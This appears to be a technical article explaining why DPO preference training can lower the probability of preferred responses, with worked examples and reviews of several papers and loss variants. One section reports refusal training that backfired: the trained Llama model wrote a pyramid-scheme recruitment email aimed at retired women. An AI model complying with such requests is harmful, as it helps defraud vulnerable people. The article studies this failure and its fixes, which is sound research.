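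*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a case in which training works as intended. GPT-4o wrote a preferred response, a rejected response and an unrelated third response to the same prompt. One training step on the preferred and rejected responses raised the probability of the preferred one, lowered that of the rejected one and barely changed that of the third. The paper calls a step's effect on related responses "semantic spillover" and suggests it as a possible cause of displacement. This is consistent with the gradient condition if related responses have gradients that point in similar directions.

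### How a single token can lose probability

The simplest case for explaining why the inner product gets so large is a pair of one-token responses.

If training could adjust every logit independently, the preferred token would always gain. The softmax terms of the two tokens cancel, so the step raises the preferred logit by $C$, lowers the rejected logit by $C$ and leaves the others alone. The preferred token's log-probability then changes by

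$$C\,(1 - p_w + p_l)$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are now the probabilities of the two tokens. This is never negative.

In a real network, the logits share parameters. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Each token also has its own list, the output vector, which is the same in every context. A token's logit is the inner product of the hidden state and that token's output vector. Razin and colleagues prove that if training changed only the output vectors, the preferred token's probability would again always rise. But training also changes the hidden state, which affects every logit at once.

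Consider a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state of (−2.08, 6.24). The pair prefers "No" to "Never". If the output vectors stay fixed, the quickest way to raise the first logit relative to the second is to move the hidden state along the difference between their output vectors, (1, 1) − (2, 1) = (−1, 0). That happens to be the output vector of "Yes". A step of 0.5 takes the hidden state to (−2.58, 6.24), with these results:

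| Token | Output vector | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 4.16 | 3.66 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Never | (2, 1) | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | 2.08 | 2.58 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

"No" was 8 times as probable as "Never" and is now about 13 times as probable, so the loss has fallen. But the probability of "No" has also fallen, and the probability of "Yes", which isn't in the pair, has more than doubled.

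The gradient condition predicts this. The gradients with respect to the hidden state are (0.1, 0.1) for "No" and (1.1, 0.1) for "Never". Their inner product is 0.12, well above the squared norm of the gradient for "No", which is 0.02.

Razin and colleagues derive a general formula for the single-token case. Write $W_w$, $W_l$ and $W_z$ for the output vectors of the preferred token, the rejected token and any other token $z$. When only the hidden state moves, the preferred token's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

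$$(1-p_w)\|W_w\|^2 + p_l\|W_l\|^2 - (1-p_w+p_l)\,W_w \cdot W_l - \sum_{z} p_z\, W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l)$$

In the example this is 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.9 − 0.1 = −0.1. The first two terms always push the preferred token's probability up. The third pulls it down when the two tokens have similar output vectors, as words with similar meanings often do. The last pulls it down when the output vectors of other probable tokens point in the direction of the step, as that of "Yes" does here.

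The example depends on keeping the output vectors fixed. If they trained at the same rate as the hidden state, they would add $(1-p_w+p_l)$ times the squared norm of the hidden state, or 0.3 × 43.3 ≈ 13. That would far outweigh the −0.1, and the probability of "No" would rise. So the example shows how a fall can happen, but not that it must. In a full network, parameters in every layer move the hidden state, and optimisers often rescale the step for each parameter, so only experiments can show which effect is larger.

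### The single-token experiment

Razin and colleagues ran that experiment on three open models, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each prompt gave a statement about whether ends justify means and asked if the model would say it, and the answer was a single token. After one pass of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on one randomly chosen prompt, with β at 0.1. They repeated this for ten prompts per setting and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

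The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over runs, and notable tokens whose probability rose. The mark ␣ stands for a space before a word. A word with this space is a different token from the same word without it.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
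| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | ␣Yes, ␣yes | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | ␣No | Yes, ␣Yes, ␣yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | ␣Yes, ␣yes | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, ␣No | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, ␣yes, ␣Yes | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, ␣Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The falls in the preferred response's probability range from 0.21 to 0.96. Tokens with a different meaning gained probability only when the two tokens in the pair had similar meanings. The tokens' output vectors may explain this. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" has a length of only 0.16 along the direction of "No" but 3.14 at right angles to it. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" therefore moves the hidden state mostly in directions that have little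 to do with "No".

These figures make the effect look larger than the definition of displacement would, because they compare the preferred token's highest probability with a later low, wherever the two occur in the run, while the definition compares the end of training with the start. In many runs the probability rose steeply and then fell part of the way back. In four of the six settings it ended above its starting value on average, by 0.18 for "Yes" in OLMo-1B, 0.71 for "Yes" and 0.84 for "No" in Gemma-2B, and 0.86 for "Sure" in Llama-3-8B. In the other two, nearly all the probability ended up on other spellings of the preferred word. In one of these, "Yes" over "No" in Llama-3-8B, "␣yes" gained 0.69 and "yes" gained 0.26.

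The rise of opposite answers was also brief. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the three tokens with the largest gains in any run, and "␣no" had gained 0.90.

Even so, the experiment shows that a preferred token can lose most of its probability while the loss falls at every step. If training had started where that probability peaked, the same steps would count as displacement. The drop occurred with one preference pair and one token position, so it requires neither shared wording nor a large dataset.

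The preferred response can also become less likely without earlier supervised fine-tuning (SFT). When Razin and colleagues skipped SFT, the largest falls in probability ranged from 0.10 to 0.99. The fall of 0.99 was temporary. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Sure" had risen by 0.88 by step 5, was overtaken by that of "␣certain" by step 25, and finished 0.99 above its starting value. They also replaced DPO with IPO, a related loss that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, and found falls of 0.01 to 0.87.

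Limited capacity is the weakest of the proposed explanations. Tajwar and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that a network might be too small to fit all its pairs, but a model with 8 billion parameters has ample room for one pair of tokens. They also pointed to the number of training pairs, and here Razin and colleagues agree that more pairs can make displacement worse. They show that, for single-token responses, another pair changes the preferred token's log-probability in proportion to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden states times

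$$\mathbf{1}[y_w = y_w'] - \mathbf{1}[y_w = y_l'] + p(y_l') - p(y_w')$$

Here $y_w'$ and $y_l'$ are the other pair's preferred and rejected tokens, $p$ is their probability after the first prompt, and each bracket is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. If the first prompt is the one that gives "No" a probability of 0.8 and "Never" and "Yes" 0.1 each, another pair that also prefers "No" to "Never" contributes 1 + 0.1 − 0.8 = 0.3, which raises "No". A pair that prefers "Yes" to "No" contributes −1 + 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.3. A pair that doesn't include "No" can also lower it. For example, a pair that prefers "Yes" to a token that is very unlikely after the first prompt contributes about −0.1, because it also raises "Yes" after the first prompt, which takes probability from "No".

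This carry-over should be common. In all three models, the inner product was positive for every two prompts in the experiment's dataset.

### Measuring similarity with hidden states

Most explanations of displacement come back to similar responses, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still lists them as the leading suspect, while noting that researchers measure similarity in different ways. Edit distance compares the words. Razin and colleagues propose a measure that compares the hidden states, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

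$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} h(x, y_{w,<t}), \quad H_l = \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} h(x, y_{l,<t})$$

Here $h(x, y_{<t})$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts token $t$. The score is the inner product of the summed hidden states of the preferred and dispreferred responses, minus the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability.

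The formula has the same form as the gradient condition, with sums of hidden states in place of gradients, because it is derived from that condition. For the output vectors, $g_w \cdot g_l$ is a sum over every pair of positions, one from each response. Each pair contributes the inner product of its two hidden states times $\rho$, the factor between −2 and 2 that described how credit passes between matching words. Razin and colleagues found that more than 69% of these factors were positive on average, and they set all of them to 1 as a simplification.

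They tested the score on UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, a set of human preferences. For each model, they ranked the pairs by score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained the model on each group separately with DPO. Ranking the groups by score perfectly matched ranking them by how much the log-probability of the preferred responses fell. It fell a great deal in the highest-scoring group and rose in the lowest. Neither edit distance nor the similarity of the final hidden states alone gave a useful ranking.

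Length may explain part of this success. Hidden states from different responses nearly always have a positive inner product (more than 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms. In the extreme case where every hidden state is the same vector of length 1, the score is

$$|y_w|\,\big(|y_l| - |y_w|\big)$$

A pair with a preferred response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 200 then scores 10,000, and swapping the two lengths gives −20,000, although the hidden states are identical. The examples that Razin and colleagues give follow this pattern. One of the highest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B has a preferred response of 210 tokens and a rejected one of 425, while one of the lowest-scoring pairs has a preferred response of 508 tokens and a rejected one of 16.

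The paper doesn't report a ranking by length difference alone, which would have been an informative comparison. It does use a version of the score divided by length to select training data for an experiment on refusals. Training on the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs still lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 45.7 in Gemma-2B-IT and 27.7 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while training on all pairs lowered it by 59.2 and 48.1. Similarity adjusted for length therefore seems to be only part of the cause.

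### Which of the loss's freedoms matters?

The DPO loss doesn't determine how a change in a response's probability is divided among its tokens, or whether the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses rise or fall together. Displacement can occur without any division among tokens, because the probability of a preferred response can fall even when it is only one token long.

The probability of the preferred response can fall as the gap widens only because the loss doesn't fix the average log-probability of the two responses. If it did, any increase in the gap would raise the log-probability of the preferred response by half that increase and lower that of the rejected one by the same amount. The margin could still be spread over the tokens in many ways, but the preferred response as a whole couldn't become less likely.

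The DPO loss doesn't constrain the common level of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities, but this alone doesn't make the preferred response's probability fall. With independent logits, that level is equally unconstrained, and the preferred token's probability still rises. The direction depends on the model's shared parameters, which link the probability of the preferred response to those of the rejected response and every other possible response.

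These shared parameters can lower the probability of the preferred response in more ways when responses are longer. With hidden states fixed, a single preferred token can't lose probability, but a longer preferred response can, because its tokens share output vectors with those of the rejected response in other contexts. The CHES score measures this effect. It is always zero for a pair of single tokens, since both sums contain only the hidden state of the prompt. Longer responses can also share words after the point where they first differ, and these words lost probability in the calculation by Yuan and colleagues. The two responses can also differ in length, which can make the rejected gradient larger.

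These additions may matter more in practice than the single-token effect. In the GPT-2 experiment, the preferred response's probability rose when the response was one word and fell only when more words followed, but the model was very small and the task was artificial. A more direct test would train only the output vectors on ordinary preference data. Any remaining fall would have to come from interactions among many positions or many pairs, because the hidden states would stay fixed.

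## Where does the lost probability go, and when does that do harm?

Probabilities sum to one, so other responses gain whatever probability the preferred and rejected responses lose. Ren and Sutherland (2024) argue in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that most of this probability goes to the tokens that were already the most likely. They call this the squeezing effect. It follows from the softmax function and is strongest when training lowers the probability of a token that was already unlikely.

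### One step against an unlikely token

Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes against the last one without pushing any other token up. The steepest way to lower its log-probability changes each logit by

$$\Delta z_i = s\,\big(p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = l]\big)$$

where $l$ is the rejected token, $s$ is the step size and the bracket is 1 for the rejected token and 0 otherwise. The rejected token's logit falls, and every other logit rises by an amount proportional to that token's own probability. A step of size 1 gives these results:

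| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 |
| D (rejected) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

Token A's probability rose by 0.103. D's probability started at only 0.01 and fell by 0.008, so the other 0.095 came from B and C, which training never targeted. B and C lost probability even though their logits rose, because A's logit rose more and the softmax depends only on differences between logits.

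For a small step, a token other than D gains probability only if its own probability is above

$$\sum_j p_j^2 - p_l$$

In the example this threshold is 0.538 − 0.01 = 0.528, so only A gains probability. The threshold is higher when the distribution is more concentrated and lower when the rejected token is more likely. If training pushes against A instead, the threshold is −0.16 and all the other tokens gain. A step of size 1 then lowers A to 0.60 and raises B to 0.28, C to 0.11 and D to 0.012. Probability therefore spreads out when training pushes against the most likely token and becomes more concentrated when it pushes against a very unlikely one.

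Ren and Sutherland prove part of this for a softmax classifier whose inputs stay fixed. The rejected option always loses probability, and the most likely of the other options always gains. Whether the remaining options gain or lose depends on the distribution. The result suggests that DPO has more trouble with rejected responses written by people or other models, because these tend to contain tokens that the trained model would rarely produce. Responses sampled from the trained model usually have higher probability.

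*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models that handle both images and text. It attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", which are rejected responses whose loss is already small but whose gradient is still too large. DPO's gradient weight gives limited protection against this because it starts at 0.5 no matter how unlikely the rejected response was before training.

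### Why the effect appears after the responses diverge

The step above only pushes a token down. At the first token where two responses differ, DPO also pushes the preferred token up. Both pushes act on the same logits, so the softmax terms cancel, as they did for one-token responses, and only the logits of the two competing tokens change. If B is preferred to D in the example, a step of size 1 raises B's probability from 0.20 to 0.41 and lowers A's from 0.70 to 0.52. Squeezing therefore can't explain the single-token experiment described earlier, in which changes to the hidden state moved probability to other words.

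After the two responses diverge, each context occurs in only one of them. A token in the rejected response is then pushed down directly, with no matching upward push in that context, and the most likely next token there can gain probability. Because the parameters are shared, the same shift may occur in similar contexts in the preferred response, where any token that wasn't already the most likely choice would tend to lose probability. Ren and Sutherland leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work, so the evidence for squeezing in whole responses is experimental.

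### Finding the missing probability

These experiments used several Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from either UltraFeedback or Anthropic's comparisons of assistant replies. They then tracked many possible responses to 500 of the training prompts, including the original pair, paraphrases of both responses, answers to other questions and random strings of words.

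During DPO, all of these responses became less probable. Paraphrases of the preferred response lost probability faster than the preferred response itself, but more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected one. This fits a mixture of direct effects on the training responses, weaker effects on similar text, and a general loss of probability.

To find where the probability had gone, the researchers recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred response. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. SFT had raised the preferred response's own log-probability by less, from −130 to −90. The rise in the sum shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated, as expected from squeezing. However, the sum doesn't describe a response that the model would write, because each position still follows the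 preferred response's earlier tokens.

Longer SFT before DPO made the later fall steeper. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to SFT making the model's predictions more concentrated and the rejected responses less likely. They tested this by running SFT on both responses in each pair before DPO, so that the rejected response would start out more likely. With Qwen1.5-1.8B, other responses then lost probability more slowly and the most likely tokens gained less.

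The change also improved the model's answers. Before DPO, the model trained on both responses won 47% of comparisons with the ordinary SFT model. After both models had four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku, on about 1,000 test questions. It also produced fewer answers that degenerated into repeated phrases. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing contributes to such repetition by making the model's most likely continuations even more likely. The experiment supports that link but doesn't isolate it, because the extra SFT also gave the model twice as many responses to learn from.

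### Curvature and gated gradients

Two studies from 2026 build on this account. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the training target. Ordinary training narrows this gap, while training against a token widens it. The gap widens fastest in the directions where the loss has the highest curvature. These are the directions that change the logits of likely tokens relative to one another.

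A small step of size $s$ against a token multiplies the part of the gap that lies in a direction with curvature λ by about

$$1 + s\,(\lambda - \rho\lambda^2)$$

Here ρ is zero in ordinary training. Luo and colleagues make it positive with sharpness-aware minimization, which computes each gradient at slightly altered parameters. If ρ is 1, growth falls by 40% in a direction with curvature 0.4 but by only 5% where curvature is 0.05. The correction therefore acts mainly where squeezing is strongest. Their version alters only the output layer when it computes the gradient, so it adds very little computation.

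With GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, this raised the probability of preferred responses, slowed the fall in the probability of rejected ones, and stopped the most likely responses from gaining probability. Like Ren and Sutherland's theory, this one assumes fixed hidden states, so these training curves are the main evidence that it applies to full language models.

Mouiche and Bahi act on the rejected response more directly. Their method, Gradient-Gated DPO (Gate-DPO), weakens the push against a rejected response once its probability is low:

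$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_w - g\,\Delta_l]\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(\alpha(q - \tau)\big)$$

As before, $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities relative to the reference model. The gate $g$ depends on $q$, the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, but $g$ is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 50$, the gate is 0.99 when $q$ is 0.2, so training hardly differs from DPO. When $q$ is 0.05, the gate is 0.08, which removes most of the downward push on the rejected response's probability.

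The gate also affects the preferred response. Training usually makes $\Delta_l$ negative, so multiplying it by a number below 1 reduces the margin in the loss. The gradient weight then stays higher for longer, and training keeps pushing the preferred response's probability up.

A second version uses the 10th percentile of the rejected token probabilities instead of the geometric mean, so a few very unlikely tokens can trigger the gate. It still applies one gate to the whole response. With τ at 0.005, this gate never falls below 0.44, so it removes at most 56% of the push.

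The table shows changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on Anthropic's comparisons. The last column is the increase in the gap between preferred and rejected responses.

| Method | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | 14.45 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | −12.20 | −20.27 | 8.86 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +1.17 | −1.42 | 8.48 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +1.30 | −3.86 | 8.90 |

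Under ordinary DPO, the log-probability of the most likely responses rose by 5.85 while that of the other kinds of response fell, as expected from the squeezing effect. Running SFT on both the preferred and rejected responses first reduced the fall for unrelated responses but not for preferred ones. Gate-DPO reversed the fall for preferred responses but made the gap between preferred and rejected responses smaller.

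This is good evidence that continuing to push down unlikely responses contributes to displacement. It doesn't show that squeezing is the mechanism, because a weaker downward push would also help if the two responses had overlapping gradients. Cal-DPO, which ties implicit rewards to fixed targets, raised the preferred responses by 1.03 without a gate.

The drop in preferred responses varied widely across models. On the same comparisons, DPO lowered them by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. The LLaMA result may be weak evidence that the model resists squeezing, because rejected responses also fell by only 0.88. The gap between preferred and rejected responses therefore grew by less than 1, compared with more than 14 in Pythia, so training barely changed LLaMA's preferences.

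Gate-DPO raised the probability of the preferred responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. There is much less evidence about the quality of its output. Mouiche and Bahi report win rates of 52.0 to 68.7% for gated versions of several methods over the ungated ones, using 30 UltraFeedback prompts and two GPT models as judges. With so few prompts, the lower end of that range is hard to distinguish from a tie.

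### When a less probable answer is harmless

The preferred response is only one wording of a good answer, and there are usually many others, so its probability can fall while the chance of a good answer rises. Suppose a question has 100 good answers, each with probability 0.005, so the model answers well half of the time. Training then lowers the preferred response to 0.001 and raises each of the other 99 to 0.0075. The preferred response is now five times less likely, but the chance of a good answer has risen from 50% to 74%.

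Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. Both kinds occurred in the single-token experiment. In some runs, probability moved to other spellings of "Yes", and in others it moved briefly to the opposite answer.

Longer responses are harder to classify. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, paraphrases of the preferred responses lost probability along with the preferred responses themselves, which is evidence that good alternatives don't always gain it. But ChatGPT wrote some of those paraphrases, and the trained model might express the same content differently. Researchers need to sample and judge the trained model's responses to learn whether displacement did harm.

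### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Refusals are a convenient test because a judge can sort almost any response to an unsafe request into refusal or compliance. Razin and colleagues took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals, and used 85% for training and the rest for testing. They trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of the prompts.

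Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred over non-refusals. When both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose the preferred response, though choosing at random gave similar results. More than 70% of the prompts had two refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal over another.

The researchers then ran DPO for one pass through the pairs, with β at 0.1. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on the test prompts fell similarly. For example, Llama had at first written two refusals to a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after DPO.

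The training aimed only at refusal, so this result can't be explained by the loss of caution that often comes with training a model to be helpful. The researchers also trained on only the pairs with two refusals, and the refusal rate dropped about as much as with the full dataset. This is the strongest evidence that displacement can cause harm, since probability moved from refusals to compliance even though none of those pairs favours compliance.

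The dataset still played a large part. When both responses are refusals, training raises the probability of one refusal while lowering that of another with much the same content. Razin and colleagues also built a "gold" dataset from SORRY-Bench's human-labelled responses, which came from a range of other models, and paired one refusal with one compliant answer in every example. DPO on these pairs raised the probability of the preferred responses and didn't reduce refusals, although it also used a learning rate five times lower.

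The table compares two fixes for training on the original dataset, showing the average change in the preferred responses' log-probability and the effect on refusals. One fix adds an SFT loss on the preferred response. The other keeps only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which measure how similar a pair's two responses are based on their hidden states.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
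|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering produced more refusals than the SFT term did, even though the probability of the preferred responses fell with filtering and rose with the SFT term. Models trained with filtering became more likely to refuse, but less likely to produce the particular refusals in the data. A drop in the preferred responses' probability is therefore not enough to cause harm, and raising it doesn't guarantee the best behaviour.

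Filtering may have worked partly because it reduced the amount of training, not only because of which pairs it selected. The filtered set has about 18 pairs, fewer than the 32 in a single training batch, while the full set fills about 12 batches. Less training could by itself limit the damage, though it wouldn't explain why refusals increased. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would help separate the effect of selection from that of less training. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made refusals drop again.

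The score also tended to be lower for pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. A simpler filter that kept only these pairs, using the labels the judge had already assigned, might have a similar effect. The filter wouldn't work for general chat, where responses don't fall into two obvious groups and a score based on hidden states could be more useful.

Discarding similar pairs also discards any useful information they contain. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs and changing how training uses them. Its method, MixDPO, builds on curriculum learning, which presents training examples in order of difficulty. With LLaMA-3-8B and UltraFeedback, MixDPO outperformed both DPO with an SFT term and DPO-Positive, the variant that penalises falls in the preferred response's probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* also keeps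 similar pairs, but uses them as comparisons that give local information about the objective instead of training on them directly with a DPO-style loss.

### Mathematics and reasoning

Displacement should be more dangerous in mathematics because a problem usually has only one right answer. When the next token has to be the last digit of a sum, any probability the correct digit loses goes to a wrong digit or to something that isn't an answer. The working before it is more flexible, since a correct solution can use different words or a different order of steps.

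Right and wrong solutions to a mathematics problem can be nearly identical, and pairs like these motivated DPO-Positive in *Smaug*. The method outperformed DPO on a range of datasets and tasks, including datasets whose responses differed a lot. Smaug-72B, a model trained with DPO-Positive, was the first open model to average more than 80% on the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard. These broad gains support DPO-Positive as a training method, but they make it harder to attribute its success to preventing errors in near-identical pairs.

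*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports a more detailed test. The researchers started with Llama-2-70B-Chat and about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem. The researchers added the dataset's own solution to those that reached the right answer, then paired these with solutions that didn't. They made up to ten pairs per problem, for a total of 55,000 to 60,000.

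They trained one model on these pairs with ordinary DPO and another with DPO plus an SFT loss on the correct solution, with that loss divided by the solution's length. The table shows the accuracy of single answers on the GSM8K test set, with other starting points and methods for comparison.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond Llama-2-70B-Chat | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
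| SFT on the correct solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 73.1% |

During ordinary DPO, the probability of the correct solutions in the training pairs fell, and it fell further when the model had gone through SFT first. It rose when the SFT term was added to the DPO loss. Pang and colleagues say this may help explain the difference in accuracy.

The results are compatible with that explanation but don't establish it. Ordinary DPO still raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points while the correct solutions were losing probability, so displacement accompanied a smaller improvement. Besides preventing this loss of probability, the SFT term trains the model to imitate correct solutions, and imitation alone raised accuracy by 9.6 points.

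The combination may work because the DPO term made the wrong solutions less probable while the SFT term helped keep the correct ones probable. SFT alone made the wrong solutions more probable almost as quickly as the correct ones, presumably because they share much of their text. Pang and colleagues then repeated the procedure three more times, each time with new solutions from the latest model, and accuracy reached 81.6%.

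*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports the opposite effect. It extends DPO to mathematics problems that a model solves over several turns, and also trains in repeated rounds. At step 200 of the third round, the average log-probabilities were:

| Training | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an SFT term | −166 | −350 | 184 |
| With an SFT term | −126 | −222 | 96 |

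The SFT term kept the preferred solutions more probable, but the model solved fewer problems. The term also roughly halved the gap between preferred and rejected solutions, which may have hurt more than the higher probability helped. The paper concludes that the extra term helps when the model hasn't yet learned enough from SFT. That could reconcile the two results, since Llama-2-70B-Chat learned a lot from imitating correct solutions.

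Neither experiment shows that displacement by itself makes a model worse at mathematics. A more direct test would hold the amount of training on correct solutions constant and measure the total probability the model gives to all correct solutions, for example by sampling many answers to each problem. Displacement is harmful if this total falls along with the probability of the preferred solution, but if the total rises, the model has only shifted probability from one correct solution to others.

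### Better answers from a less probable preferred response

In ordinary chat, falling probabilities often go together with better answers. Ren and Sutherland's unmodified DPO model clearly showed the squeezing effect, yet after four passes of DPO it beat the SFT model it started from in 67% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 64% of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku. They excluded degenerate responses from these comparisons, so the figures don't reflect the repetition that squeezing may cause, but they report excluding only a few.

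*AIPO* (2024) also found that performance improved while preferred and rejected responses both lost log-probability. It used α-DPO, a variant that gives more weight to how the reference model ranks the two responses. The paper still adds an SFT term, on the grounds that rapid changes in what a model writes may make training unstable.

Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's record on general instruction following that displacement is often benign there. Many of the outlier tokens that Im and colleagues measured are line breaks and commas, which suggests how displacement can be harmless. Suppose one line break in a preferred response has a log-ratio of −10. If the model continues the paragraph at that point instead, the response is no worse for the reader.

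The same drop of 10 in the preferred response's log-probability could instead come entirely from the word "cannot" at the start of a refusal. The model would then be likely to comply with the request.

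## Does holding up the probability of whole responses help?

Several variants of DPO try to prevent displacement by acting on the common level of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities, which the ordinary loss leaves free. We can compare these variants by lowering both log-probabilities equally and checking whether the loss rises. Suppose β is 0.1 and, relative to the reference model, the preferred response has gained 1 in log-probability and the rejected one has lost 1 ($\Delta_w = 1$, $\Delta_l = -1$). If both then fall by 2, to −1 and −3, the preferred response goes from 2.7 times its reference probability to 37% of it, but the margin stays at 0.2 and the DPO loss at 0.598.

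### Five changes to the loss

DPO-Positive, the variant from *Smaug*, adds a penalty inside the sigmoid when the preferred response is less probable than under the reference model:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta_w)]\big)$$

This removes the freedom only below the reference level. Above that level the loss is the same as DPO's, so a preferred response that has gained 3 units can lose them all without raising the loss if the gap stays the same. Below it, for each further unit that both responses lose, the gap must grow by λ units to keep the loss the same.

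An SFT term adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

It penalises every fall, even above the reference level, and it keeps rewarding increases until the preferred response has a probability of 1.

C2-DPO penalises movement of the pair as a whole. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, the first version of the C2-DPO paper, give two forms. One keeps the sum of the two log-probabilities near its reference value:

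$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,(\Delta_w + \Delta_l)^2$$

The other keeps the total probability $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ near its reference value by penalising the squared change in the log of that total. If training met either constraint exactly, the level would be fixed. In the earlier example, both responses started with probability 0.1, and the preferred one had to become four times as probable as the rejected one. Fixing the sum of the log-probabilities gives 0.2 and 0.05, and fixing the total probability gives 0.16 and 0.04. Model (iii), in which both probabilities fell, meets neither constraint.

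The two forms differ more for long responses, whose log-probabilities can be tens of units apart. The total then nearly equals the larger of the two probabilities. If the preferred response has the larger probability, the constraint keeps that probability close to its reference value, however far the rejected response's probability falls.

SquaredPO multiplies each log-ratio by a factor that grows as the response loses probability:

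$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_w e^{-\Delta_w} - \Delta_l e^{-\Delta_l}]\big)$$

The factor comes from replacing the KL penalty with one that is smallest at the reference probability. Pipano and colleagues interpret the factor as a separate β for each response. When a preferred response's probability falls, its β rises, and they expect this stronger regularisation to counteract the fall.

DPO-Shift gives the rejected response less weight:

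$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_w - f \Delta_l]\big), \qquad 0 < f < 1$$

In *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), $f$ either stays fixed or moves linearly towards or away from 1 during training.

### Which losses rise when both responses fall

Training follows the gradient, so it also matters how hard each loss pushes on each response. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) describes a loss by two coefficients, $d_w$ for the upward push on the preferred response and $d_l$ for the downward push on the rejected one. In DPO they are always equal. Putting them into the earlier calculation for a small step on one pair, and assuming that the gradients have a positive inner product, the preferred response rises and the rejected one falls when

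$$\frac{g_w \cdot g_l}{\|g_w\|^2} \;<\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;<\; \frac{\|g_l\|^2}{g_w \cdot g_l}$$

When the ratio is below this range, the probabilities of both responses fall, and when it is above, both rise. In the earlier example of preferring "No" to "Never", the range is 6 to about 10, so DPO's ratio of 1 was far too low.

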